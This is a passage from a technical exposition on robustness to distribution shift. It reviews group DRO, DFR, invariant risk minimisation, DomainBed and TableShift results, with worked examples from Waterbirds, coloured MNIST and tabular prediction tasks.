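Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and one group has a loss of 2 while the other three each have a loss of 0.1. If the losses stayed the same for ten turns per group, the first group's weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.69, and its examples would then change the network almost seven times as much as examples from the other groups. In practice, the first group's loss falls as the network learns from it, and another group may become the worst.

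Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the proof does not cover the Waterbirds classifier. Each pass through the data takes less than 5 per cent longer than in ordinary training. Training requires a group label for every image, but the finished network can classify new images without one.

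### Why the method did little at first

With the usual training settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent. Sagawa and colleagues describe their results with these settings as no improvement, which understates the gain on Waterbirds but is right for their other two datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Worst-group accuracy there was 41.1 per cent with or without group DRO. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 65.7 to 66.4 per cent.

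The cause is memorisation. A large network can memorise all 4,795 training images, and after 300 passes through the data both methods classified every one correctly. When the loss is close to zero in all four groups, it makes almost no difference which group the adversary emphasises. The network has learned the 56 waterbirds on land as individual pictures, which does not help it classify new images from that group.

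Sagawa and colleagues therefore used regularisation to prevent the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They either penalised large parameters ten thousand times more strongly than usual or stopped training after a single pass through the data.

| Waterbirds, accuracy on new images (%) | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
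|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Regularisation on its own greatly reduced accuracy on the rare groups. A network that can't fit every image has to make some errors, and ordinary training puts them where they raise the average loss least. Under the strong penalty, ordinary training's worst-group accuracy was 35.7 per cent even on the training images, compared with 97.5 per cent for group DRO. The adversary makes a real difference only when the network can't fit all the groups at once.

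Accuracy still dropped more from training to test in small groups. With the strong penalty and group DRO, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant. At $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so the adversary puts more weight on the small group than it would based on training loss alone. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, and average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

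These results depended on a favourable validation set, the separate images on which engineers compare settings such as $C$ and the penalty strength. Sagawa and colleagues made the pictures themselves, so they could place half the birds of each type on land and half on water in that set. They warn that choosing settings would be harder and noisier if the validation images were as unbalanced as the training images.

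### Simpler rivals on the same birds

An engineer who knows the groups could train the network on equal numbers of examples from each. Sagawa and colleagues compared this kind of reweighting with the other methods after tuning each one. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7 per cent for ordinary training, 88.0 for reweighting and 91.4 for group DRO. Most of the gain on this dataset therefore comes from knowing the groups and balancing them, and group DRO's adversary adds only 3.4 points.

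Choosing the weights adversarially mattered more on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy was 66.4 per cent with ordinary training, slightly lower with reweighting at 64.8, and 77.7 with group DRO. Reweighting gives small groups extra weight, but a small group may be easy to learn, and the extra weight then comes at the expense of groups that need it. Group DRO sets its weights by the loss instead. If the losses are convex, some set of fixed weights always yields the same model as DRO. Otherwise, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

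Kirichenko and colleagues introduced another alternative, deep feature reweighting (DFR), in 2023. It assumes that an ordinarily trained network has learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds, and that only its last layer relies too heavily on the backgrounds. DFR therefore retrains only that layer, using a small set with equally many images from each group. A balanced set drawn from the Waterbirds training data can have at most 56 images per group. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds came within half a percentage point of group DRO's, and its average accuracy was much higher. On CelebA, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 80.7 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for group DRO.

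| Method on Waterbirds | Group labels on training images | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 97.3 | 62.6 | Jo and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | No | 89.3 | 83.8 | Jo and colleagues |
| SSA | No | 92.2 | 89.0 | Jo and colleagues |
| Reweighting | Yes | 95.1 | 88.0 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Retraining the last layer (DFR) | Yes | 97.0 | 90.2 | Jo and colleagues |
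| Group DRO | Yes | 92.7 | 90.6 | Jo and colleagues |

A program that classified images by background alone could reach an average accuracy of 95 per cent, which is higher than the average for group DRO. An engineer who chose between the two on average accuracy would therefore pick the program that uses no information about the bird.

DRO based on CVaR needs no group labels, because it concentrates training on the fraction $\alpha$ of images with the highest loss, whatever their group. To focus on a group as small as the 56 waterbirds on land, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.012. But the 1.2 per cent of images with the highest loss need not be those 56. They may include mislabelled images, since Waterbirds counts three species of landbird, among them the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. A network that correctly classifies a meadowlark as a landbird has a high loss on it, and CVaR would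 then push the network towards the wrong label. Memorisation is as much of an obstacle here as for group DRO, because once the network has memorised the training images, none of them has a high loss.

Just Train Twice uses a similar signal. It trains one network, treats the images it misclassifies as a stand-in for the rare groups, and gives them extra weight when training a second network. SSA instead uses a small set of images with group labels to predict the groups of the training images, then applies group DRO. SSA did better than Just Train Twice on the worst group and came within two points of group DRO with full group labels.

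### When a rare group changes from within

Group DRO protects against any change in the proportions of the groups, but it assumes that the rare images in training are typical of their group, which is a strong assumption with 56 images. Jo and colleagues tested it by splitting the waterbirds on land by species, so that the training images showed only waterfowl and the test images only seabirds.

Jo and colleagues had corrected the three mislabelled species in the shifted version of Waterbirds but not in the original, so group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6 per cent before the shift to 91.7 after it. With correct labels in both versions, it fell from 94.1 to 91.7 per cent. Correcting the labels changed the score more than the shift did, so differences of a point or two between methods on the original Waterbirds mean little.

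The drop in accuracy was much larger on CelebA. Jo and colleagues used only blond men without glasses for training and only blond men with glasses for testing. Worst-group accuracy under group DRO fell from 89.3 to 59.8 per cent, and under DFR from 80.7 to 50.3.

The groups that did not change probably explain the difference. Seabirds still appeared on water in the Waterbirds training set, always with the correct label, so the network could learn what they look like. But in the altered CelebA set, every man with glasses had dark hair. The change had created a new spurious feature, and the adversary could not use the four named groups to separate men with glasses from other men.

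Jo and colleagues responded by letting the adversary move each example a short distance within the network's internal representation, in whichever direction raises the loss, as well as choose the mix of groups. The distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, so examples from small groups may move further. An adversary that only reweights the data cannot produce a seabird on land from a set that has none, just as the driver's adversary could not close a bridge to which the model gave zero probability. Moving the examples partly overcomes this limitation. Worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent on the shifted birds and 72.1 per cent on the shifted portraits. The portrait figure is still 18 points below the method's result on the original portraits.

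### Eight examples and uncertain labels

Many medical applications don't have even 56 examples of a rare group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested correction methods with far fewer. They used nine variants of five image datasets other than Waterbirds. In eight of the nine variants, each rare group had eight images for training and two for validation.

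One dataset contains microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, used to train networks to detect breast cancer. The hospitals' images differ in colour, and Delzer and Bender arranged the data so that colour predicted cancer. In the version with the strongest link between colour and cancer, an ordinarily trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 9.2 per cent. Group DRO raised this to 53.9 per cent and DFR to 23.0 per cent. Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine dataset variants, and in six of those the gain was between about 19 and 49 percentage points. The two small gains were for blond hair in CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 38.2 to 39.4 per cent in one version and from 40.6 to 43.0 per cent in the other. With group DRO, worst-group accuracy stayed below 76 per cent in every variant.

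The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender co-invented. It generates altered versions of the training images, uses a teacher to check whether the correct label has changed, and adds the informative images to the training data. In these experiments the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so CFKD had information that group DRO lacked.

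The study's design also put the older methods at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks after ordinary training, when most had already memorised the rare images, so the adversary again had almost no loss to work on at the start. For DFR, they retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, although DFR's inventors recommend fresh ones. The study is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to repair a finished model with eight examples, but only weak evidence of how group DRO performs when engineers use it from the start.

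Delzer and Bender found that the settings with the best validation score sometimes performed poorly on the large test set. With two validation images from a rare group, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Their finding applies to every method that has to be tuned on data with so few examples of a group.

Delzer and Bender also tried to do without hand-made group labels. They used SpRAy, a tool that maps which parts of each image influenced the network's decision and clusters images with similar maps. Even with manual help, it gave usable labels for only five of the nine variants. In one of those five, it assigned 30 images to a rare group, but only six belonged there. When they trained group DRO with SpRAy's labels on the second version of the tissue data, worst-group accuracy was 38.6 per cent, compared with 42.1 per cent for the uncorrected network and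 75.6 per cent for group DRO with the true labels.

On the other version of the tissue data, SpRAy sorted some images by a black bar covering part of the picture. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it was also a spurious feature. An engineer who had defined the groups by hospital would have missed it.

Labels don't have to be perfect, however. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with a label for lipstick in place of the one for gender, and added four irrelevant labels, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 with the correct groups and 37.8 with ordinary training. So a rough stand-in for the right feature can be enough, but someone still has to suspect that the feature matters.

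### How large the uncertainty set should be

Group DRO lets the adversary choose any mix of groups, so it needs no limit on how far the proportions may move. If the adversary can also change the examples, somebody has to set a radius that limits how far the distribution may move from the training data. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of radius for DRO in which the uncertainty set contains all distributions within a Wasserstein distance $r$ of the training data. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

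Let $d$ be the distance between the distribution behind the training data and the one in deployment, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data move. Li and colleagues compare the trained model's loss in deployment with the lowest loss that any model could have there. They proved that, with high probability, the difference is at most

$$L \cdot \max(d - r,\ 0) \;+\; \Lambda_r \;+\; \text{terms that do not depend on } r.$$

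The first term is the part of the shift that the uncertainty set does not cover. The second, $\Lambda_r$, is how much the worst distribution in the set raises the loss of the model that is best for the training distribution. Increasing $r$ by a small amount lowers the first term by $L$ times that amount and raises the second by at most as much, so the bound falls or stays level until $r = d$. Beyond that point the first term is zero, and a larger radius can only increase $\Lambda_r$.

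A designer who knows the size of the shift but not its direction should therefore set the radius to that size. If the designer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, the bounds of Li and colleagues can favour robust satisficing instead. This method fixes an acceptable loss and limits how fast the loss may rise above it as the data move away from the training set.

The theorem limits how bad the result can be, but it doesn't guarantee that DRO will beat ordinary training. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the two terms cancel exactly up to $r = d$, and DRO makes the same decision as ordinary training for every radius below 1. The theorem also doesn't give a value for $d$. Li and colleagues stress that there is no principled way to choose the radius from the training data alone, since the data contain no information about how deployment will differ. For the bird classifier,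 somebody would have to know how far seabirds lie from waterfowl before seeing any seabirds on land.

### The same objective in training language models to reason

Engineers have also used group DRO to make language models better at mathematics. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training reinforces the correct ones. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that this method treats all problems alike, and that much of the training therefore goes to problems the model can already solve.

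Their method sorts problems into bins by how often the model has recently solved them, so people don't need to label the groups. A problem moves to another bin as the model improves. One version gives more weight in training to bins with a high average loss, much as in the bird example. Another keeps the weights equal but gives some bins more attempts per problem than others, while keeping the overall average at four attempts per problem.

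Panaganti and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 14,000 mathematics problems. They measured pass@8, the share of test problems for which at least one of eight answers is correct. For the largest model, pass@8 rose from 62.0 per cent with the standard method to 67.6 with reweighting and 67.8 with the reallocated attempts. The 4-billion-parameter model gained most, from 56.3 to 63.7 per cent with reweighting. In a smaller experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, they also measured single-answer accuracy on the worst group, which rose from 33.9 to 39.6 per cent.

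These are gains in ability, and they are little evidence of whether a model is safe in deployment. The bins sort problems by difficulty, whereas a safety engineer would want to identify the conditions under which a model does harm, and nothing in the training or the tests concerns harm. The models were also trained on problems whose answers a program can check, which is rarely possible for a user's request. Pass@8 is misleading as a measure of safety because it counts a problem as solved even if seven of the eight answers are wrong.

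## Learning what stays the same in coloured digits

In the Waterbirds experiments, somebody had to know that the background was misleading and label it in every image. Causal learning methods are meant to identify misleading features by comparing data from several environments, such as two hospitals.

### Causes and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, showing how that variable gets its value. The variables on the right-hand side of an equation are the direct causes, or causal parents, of the variable on the left. Most equations also include random noise. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a graph.

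Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use an example with three variables. To make it concrete, let $X_1$ be a patient's exposure to a virus, $Y$ the severity of the illness and $X_2$ the patient's temperature, each measured from its average. The graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, and the equations are

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1),$$

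where $N(0, \sigma^2)$ is normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others unchanged. A drug that holds every patient's temperature at normal replaces the third equation with $X_2 \leftarrow 0$. Temperature then no longer indicates severity, but severity still depends on exposure as before, because the drug did not change the second equation. In general, the relation between a variable and its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on the other variables. This assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism, which may be wrong in a particular case. If the drug also weakened the virus, for example, it would change the second equation too.

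Ordinary training does not favour the cause over other predictors. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best linear prediction of severity from both variables is $(X_1 + 10X_2)/11$, which relies mostly on temperature. Its mean squared error is 0.9, compared with 10 for a prediction from exposure alone. When patients start taking the drug, the error of the two-variable model rises to about 18, while that of the exposure-only model stays at 10.

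Data from two environments can reveal the difference. If $\sigma^2$ is 20 in another hospital, the best weights on the two variables change from 1/11 and 10/11 to 1/21 and 20/21. When exposure is the only variable used, its best weight is 1 in both hospitals.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this observation into a statistical procedure in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. For every possible set of input variables, the procedure tests whether a regression on those variables has the same coefficients and error distribution in all environments. It reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

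If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5 per cent of the time, then with at least 95 per cent probability every reported variable is a direct cause. This is because the set of true causes passes its test with that probability, and when it does, no variable outside it can be in every set that passes. With data from only one environment, the empty set also passes, so the procedure reports nothing. It can identify more causes when there are more environments and they differ more.

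The guarantee requires that no intervention acts directly on the outcome, and the basic version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its causes. The noise in severity differs between the two hospitals in the example, so even the correct set of variables fails the test. The number of sets is also a problem, since 30 variables have more than a billion subsets. An image has many thousands of pixels, and no set of them causes the label in any useful sense.

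Pearl and Bareinboim study a related problem, in which the researcher already knows the causal graph and wants to apply the result of an experiment to another population. In *External Validity* (2014), they imagine a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and ask what the effect would be in New York, where people are older on average. If $z$ stands for age and $P^*$ for probabilities in New York, the answer is

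$$P^*(y \mid \text{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid \text{do}(x), z)\,P^*(z),$$

where $\text{do}(x)$ means that the experimenter sets the treatment to $x$. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger patients and 30 in older ones. If 30 per cent of patients are older in Los Angeles and 50 per cent in New York, the average effect is 16 points in Los Angeles and 20 in New York.

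Suppose the trial recorded language skills instead of age. If New Yorkers acquire these skills earlier and the ages are the same in both cities, the effect stays at 16 points and reweighting by skill would be a mistake. If the difference in skills reflects a difference in age, the researcher has to adjust. The recorded data can look identical in the two cases, so the researcher has to know which mechanism differs. Pearl and Bareinboim mark on the graph the mechanisms that may differ, and give rules for deciding whether the effect in the new population can be calculated from the trial and ordinary observations of that population.

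### Shape against colour

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that works on images and does not require a causal graph. They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which they altered in three steps:

1. Give each digit from 0 to 4 the label 0, and each digit from 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 0.25.
3. Colour the image red if its label is now 1 and green if it is 0, but reverse the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

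The graph has the same form as in the medical example, since the digit's shape influences the label and the label influences the colour. A program that used only shape could be right 75 per cent of the time in every environment. A program that used only colour would be right 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but 10 per cent in the test environment.

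Without the flipped labels, the task would be much easier, because shape would predict the label perfectly and a model trained in the ordinary way would gain little by using colour. The flips make colour, the spurious feature, a better predictor than shape during training.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
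| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible use of shape alone | 75 | 75 |

The network trained in the ordinary way did much worse than guessing in the test. Its training accuracy was 87.4 per cent, slightly above the 85 per cent that predicting from colour gives on average, so it must have memorised some of the random label flips. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), came within about six percentage points of the test accuracy of a network given no colour information.

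Group DRO would not solve this problem if the groups were the two training environments. Colour predicts the label correctly at least 80 per cent of the time in any mixture of them, so even the worst mixture favours relying on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst loss among the environments leads to a solution that ordinary training could also reach with some fixed weighting of them. Groups defined by label and colour would help, but defining them requires knowing that colour is the problem.

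### How IRM works

IRM splits the network into a part $\Phi$ that turns an image into features and a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the expected loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible for these features in every training environment. If $\Phi$ extracts only the colour, the best classifier gives a red image an 80 per cent probability of having label 1 in the first environment and 90 per cent in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. If $\Phi$ extracts only the shape, the best classifier gives the label indicated by the shape a 75 per cent probability in both environments, which satisfies the constraint.

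It is hard to solve this problem directly, because checking the constraint means solving another optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself and multiplies it by a fixed number, $w = 1$:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The second term measures whether a slightly larger or smaller multiplier would reduce the loss in environment $e$. A network that uses only colour and is always 85 per cent confident is overconfident in the first environment, where a smaller multiplier would help, and underconfident in the second, where a larger one would. For the usual logarithmic loss, the gradients with respect to the multiplier are about +0.087 and −0.087. A network that uses only shape and is 75 per cent confident has a gradient of zero in both environments.

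The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In this example, the colour network has the lower prediction loss, so the shape network has the lower total loss only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. Accuracy in the training environments is a poor guide for choosing $\lambda$, because the colour network is more accurate there.

### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear version of IRM finds a predictor that works everywhere if it is trained on enough environments that differ sufficiently, but the number required can grow with the number of inputs. They had no such proof for nonlinear networks. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) derived an exact threshold for the number of environments needed in a linear model and showed how IRM can fail in the nonlinear case.

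In their model, each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two kinds of hidden features. The invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which depend on the environment $e$. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from $E$ environments.

If the mixture is linear and $E > d_e$, the solution to the IRM problem uses only invariant features, apart from rare special cases. If $E \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so the best invariant predictor does not solve the IRM problem.

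To prove this, Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a direction $p$ of length 1 such that, for some constant $\tilde\mu$,

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\, \tilde\mu \quad \text{in every training environment.}$$

Each environment adds one linear equation, and $p$ has $d_e$ components, so a solution exists when there are no more environments than components. Combining the environmental features along $p$ gives a feature with mean $y\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Its best weight is twice its mean (for $y = 1$) divided by its variance, which is $2\tilde\mu$ in every environment. The combined feature therefore satisfies the constraint just as a truly invariant feature would, and using it lowers the loss.

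For example, suppose there are two environmental features, such as colour and line thickness, both with variance 1. Their means are (1, 2) in one training environment and (2, 1) in the other. The sum of the two features has the same relation to the label in both environments, and a classifier based on it is right about 98 per cent of the time. In a new environment with means (−1, −1), its accuracy falls to about 8 per cent. A third, suitably different training environment would have ruled out this classifier. The coloured digits have only one environmental feature, which may explain why two environments were enough, although the network was not linear.

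With a nonlinear network, even more than $d_e$ environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues place a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment, then construct a network that uses only invariant features inside the balls and all features outside them. Nearly all training examples fall inside, so the IRM penalty is tiny. With 100 environmental features and moderately large balls, fewer than 4 in a million training examples fall outside. In a sufficiently different test environment, nearly all examples fall outside, so the network behaves like an ordinarily trained one. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on more than about 97 per cent of test examples.

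This proves that such a network exists, but not that training would find it. A rule that switches behaviour just outside the training data is contrived, and the IRM network for coloured digits did not behave that way. Still, the result means that a low IRM objective is not evidence of good performance in a distant environment. If the training environments cover the possible ones well enough to rule out such networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do as well as IRM.

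### DomainBed

Researchers had meanwhile proposed dozens of methods for learning from several environments, but tested them with different networks, data and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also worked on the IRM paper, introduced a common test called DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

DomainBed contained seven image datasets, including the coloured digits, rotated digits, photographs from wildlife cameras in different places, and collections that mix photographs with drawings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM and group DRO with one group per environment. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

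They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings: testing on held-back images from the training environments, leaving out each training environment in turn, and testing on images from the hidden environment itself. The last is unrealistic, because a team that had labelled images from the new environment could train on them.

| Accuracy on hidden environments (%) | Coloured digits, tuned on training environments | Coloured digits, tuned on hidden environment | All seven datasets, tuned on training environments | All seven datasets, tuned on hidden environment |
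|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0 | 58.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 57.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 51.8 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 69.4 |

CORAL and MMD try to make the distribution of features similar in all environments. With each of the three ways of tuning, no other method had an average more than one point above that of ordinary training.

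On the coloured digits, the scores are averages over three hidden environments, so they are not directly comparable with the 66.9 per cent in the original experiment. IRM did no better than ordinary training when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned it on the training environments, but led by almost 12 points when they tuned it on the hidden one. When the environment with reversed colours is hidden, colour still predicts the label in images held back from the training environments, so tuning on those images favours settings that let the network use colour. IRM could reduce the reliance on colour, but finding settings that did so required data from the hidden environment.

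The other six datasets are a weaker test of IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the environments in these datasets change how the images look but probably not which label is right for an image, so they may contain no strong spurious feature for IRM to remove. Most of IRM's one-point deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7 per cent and ordinary training scored 41.2. Without DomainNet, the two methods' averages differ by only 0.2 points.

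Ordinary training also compared better with other methods than it had in earlier papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked their results against earlier work on four datasets, and ordinary training beat the best published average. They credit a larger network, randomly altered copies of the training images and careful tuning, and acknowledge that some of the other methods might still gain from similar improvements.

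### What later work has changed

Five years later, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, still found that methods designed for several environments do not consistently beat ordinary training in fair comparisons. They attribute this to the theory behind such methods, which usually assumes many diverse environments, while real datasets have only a few. With few environments, no one can check whether a feature is truly invariant, and a penalty may remove information the network needs.

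Ensembles, which combine several networks or average one network's parameters from different points in its training, have done better. Vuong and colleagues report that SWAD, which averages parameters, beats ordinary training by a large margin, and argue that ensembles help because they preserve more of the useful information in the images. They also prove that a model which is optimal in all training environments will work in new ones if training covers every combination of causal and spurious features. This result supports using broader training data.

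Results outside image classification have also been modest. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and IRM improved little on ordinary training. The size of any gain depended on the amount of data and on how common and strong the spurious correlation was. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, concludes from DomainBed and a similar benchmark that tuning and data coverage can matter as much as the choice of method.

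David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM and DomainBed papers, now accepts that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), he gives two reasons: a single label per example carries too little information to identify a mechanism, and the optimisation problem is very hard to solve. He still defends invariance as the goal. A language model whose training text endlessly repeated that Berlin is the capital of France would learn to say so, but a reader who checked newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers would find that the claim did not hold across sources. Lopez-Paz therefore suggests testing a language model's statements for invariance when it is in use, which would not require solving the IRM problem during training.

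### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

The disappointing results concern particular training methods. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a more general argument for causal learning. It proves that any agent that copes with a large enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, however its developers trained it.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. A shift $\sigma$ is an intervention on the other variables, such as fixing one at a chosen value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If its regret is at most $\delta$ under every such shift, then someone who sees only its policies can reconstruct a causal model with probabilities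 $P'$ that satisfy

$$|P'(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i) - P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

for the variables that influence the utility. The error $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. At $\delta = 0$ the reconstruction also recovers all the arrows between these variables, while for larger values it may miss weak ones.

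The proof works by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must bet on whether a patient is ill, and exposure to a virus causes illness with an unknown probability $p$. An experimenter tells the agent that the patient will be exposed with probability $q$ and will otherwise certainly be healthy. The probability of illness is then $qp$, so a perfect agent bets on illness only when $qp$ exceeds 0.5. If it switches at $q = 0.625$, $p$ must be 0.8. Similar bets about an unexposed patient show whether exposure makes a difference, and bets about a patient whose temperature is fixed show whether temperature causes the illness or only results from it.

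The theorem assumes that the agent does well under every mixture of these interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it cannot observe. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and it excludes a few finely balanced tasks in which a variable never affects the expected utility. It doesn't cover driving and most other tasks with a sequence of actions, because the decisions in these tasks change the environment that determines the utility. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to these tasks. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the causal model.

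Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't favour IRM or any other training method. It shows that a robust agent has causal knowledge, but not how to build such an agent, and a method designed to learn causes may fail to learn them. Richens and Everitt warn that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. If the training data fit two causal graphs equally well, such as one in which the features cause the label and one in which the label causes the features, no method can tell from those data alone which graph is right. The theorem then implies that no method can guarantee good decisions under all the shifts.

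The theorem is equally compatible with ordinary training on enough varied data. Richens and Everitt mention a language model that other researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training data.

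## Testing causal predictors on sixteen real prediction tasks

In the coloured digits experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues knew which feature was misleading because they had added it. Data in tables allow a similar test on real problems. Each row describes a person, a hospital stay or a college, and each column holds a meaningful feature, such as age or education. Researchers can therefore look up whether a feature causes the outcome, train one model on the causes alone and another on every column, and see which does better in a new environment.

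### The TableShift benchmark

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) collected 15 prediction tasks with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a person has diabetes, earns at least $56,000 a year or voted in a presidential election. For each task, they held back part of the data as a new environment. For example, the training data for the income task include no one from New England, and the training data for the voting task include no one from the South. Where there was no obvious environment to hold back, they picked the one in which standard methods lost the most accuracy, which if anything puts those methods at a disadvantage.

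The study compared 19 methods. Three of them, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, are versions of gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The others were an ordinary neural network, five networks designed for tabular data, four kinds of DRO, and six methods, including IRM, that compare several training environments. The study tried 100 settings of each method on each task and chose among them using held-out data from the training environments.

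Methods that were more accurate in the training environments were usually also more accurate in the new one, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. Part of this correlation is trivial, because some tasks are easy in every environment, but the pattern also appears among methods tested on the same tasks. The averages below cover the nine tasks on which all six methods in the table ran. The methods rank in the same order in the last two columns.

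| Accuracy (%) | Diabetes, new environment | Income, new environment | College completion, new environment | Nine tasks, training environments | Nine tasks, new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner training label | 82.6 | 60.2 | 68.9 | 78.9 | 72.5 |
| CatBoost | 83.3 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 85.3 | 81.8 |
| XGBoost | 83.2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.2 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
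| DRO | 83.2 | 81.8 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 79.4 |
| Group DRO | 83.2 | 81.3 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 79.1 |
| IRM | 82.6 | 69.9 | 74.6 | 80.0 | 74.9 |

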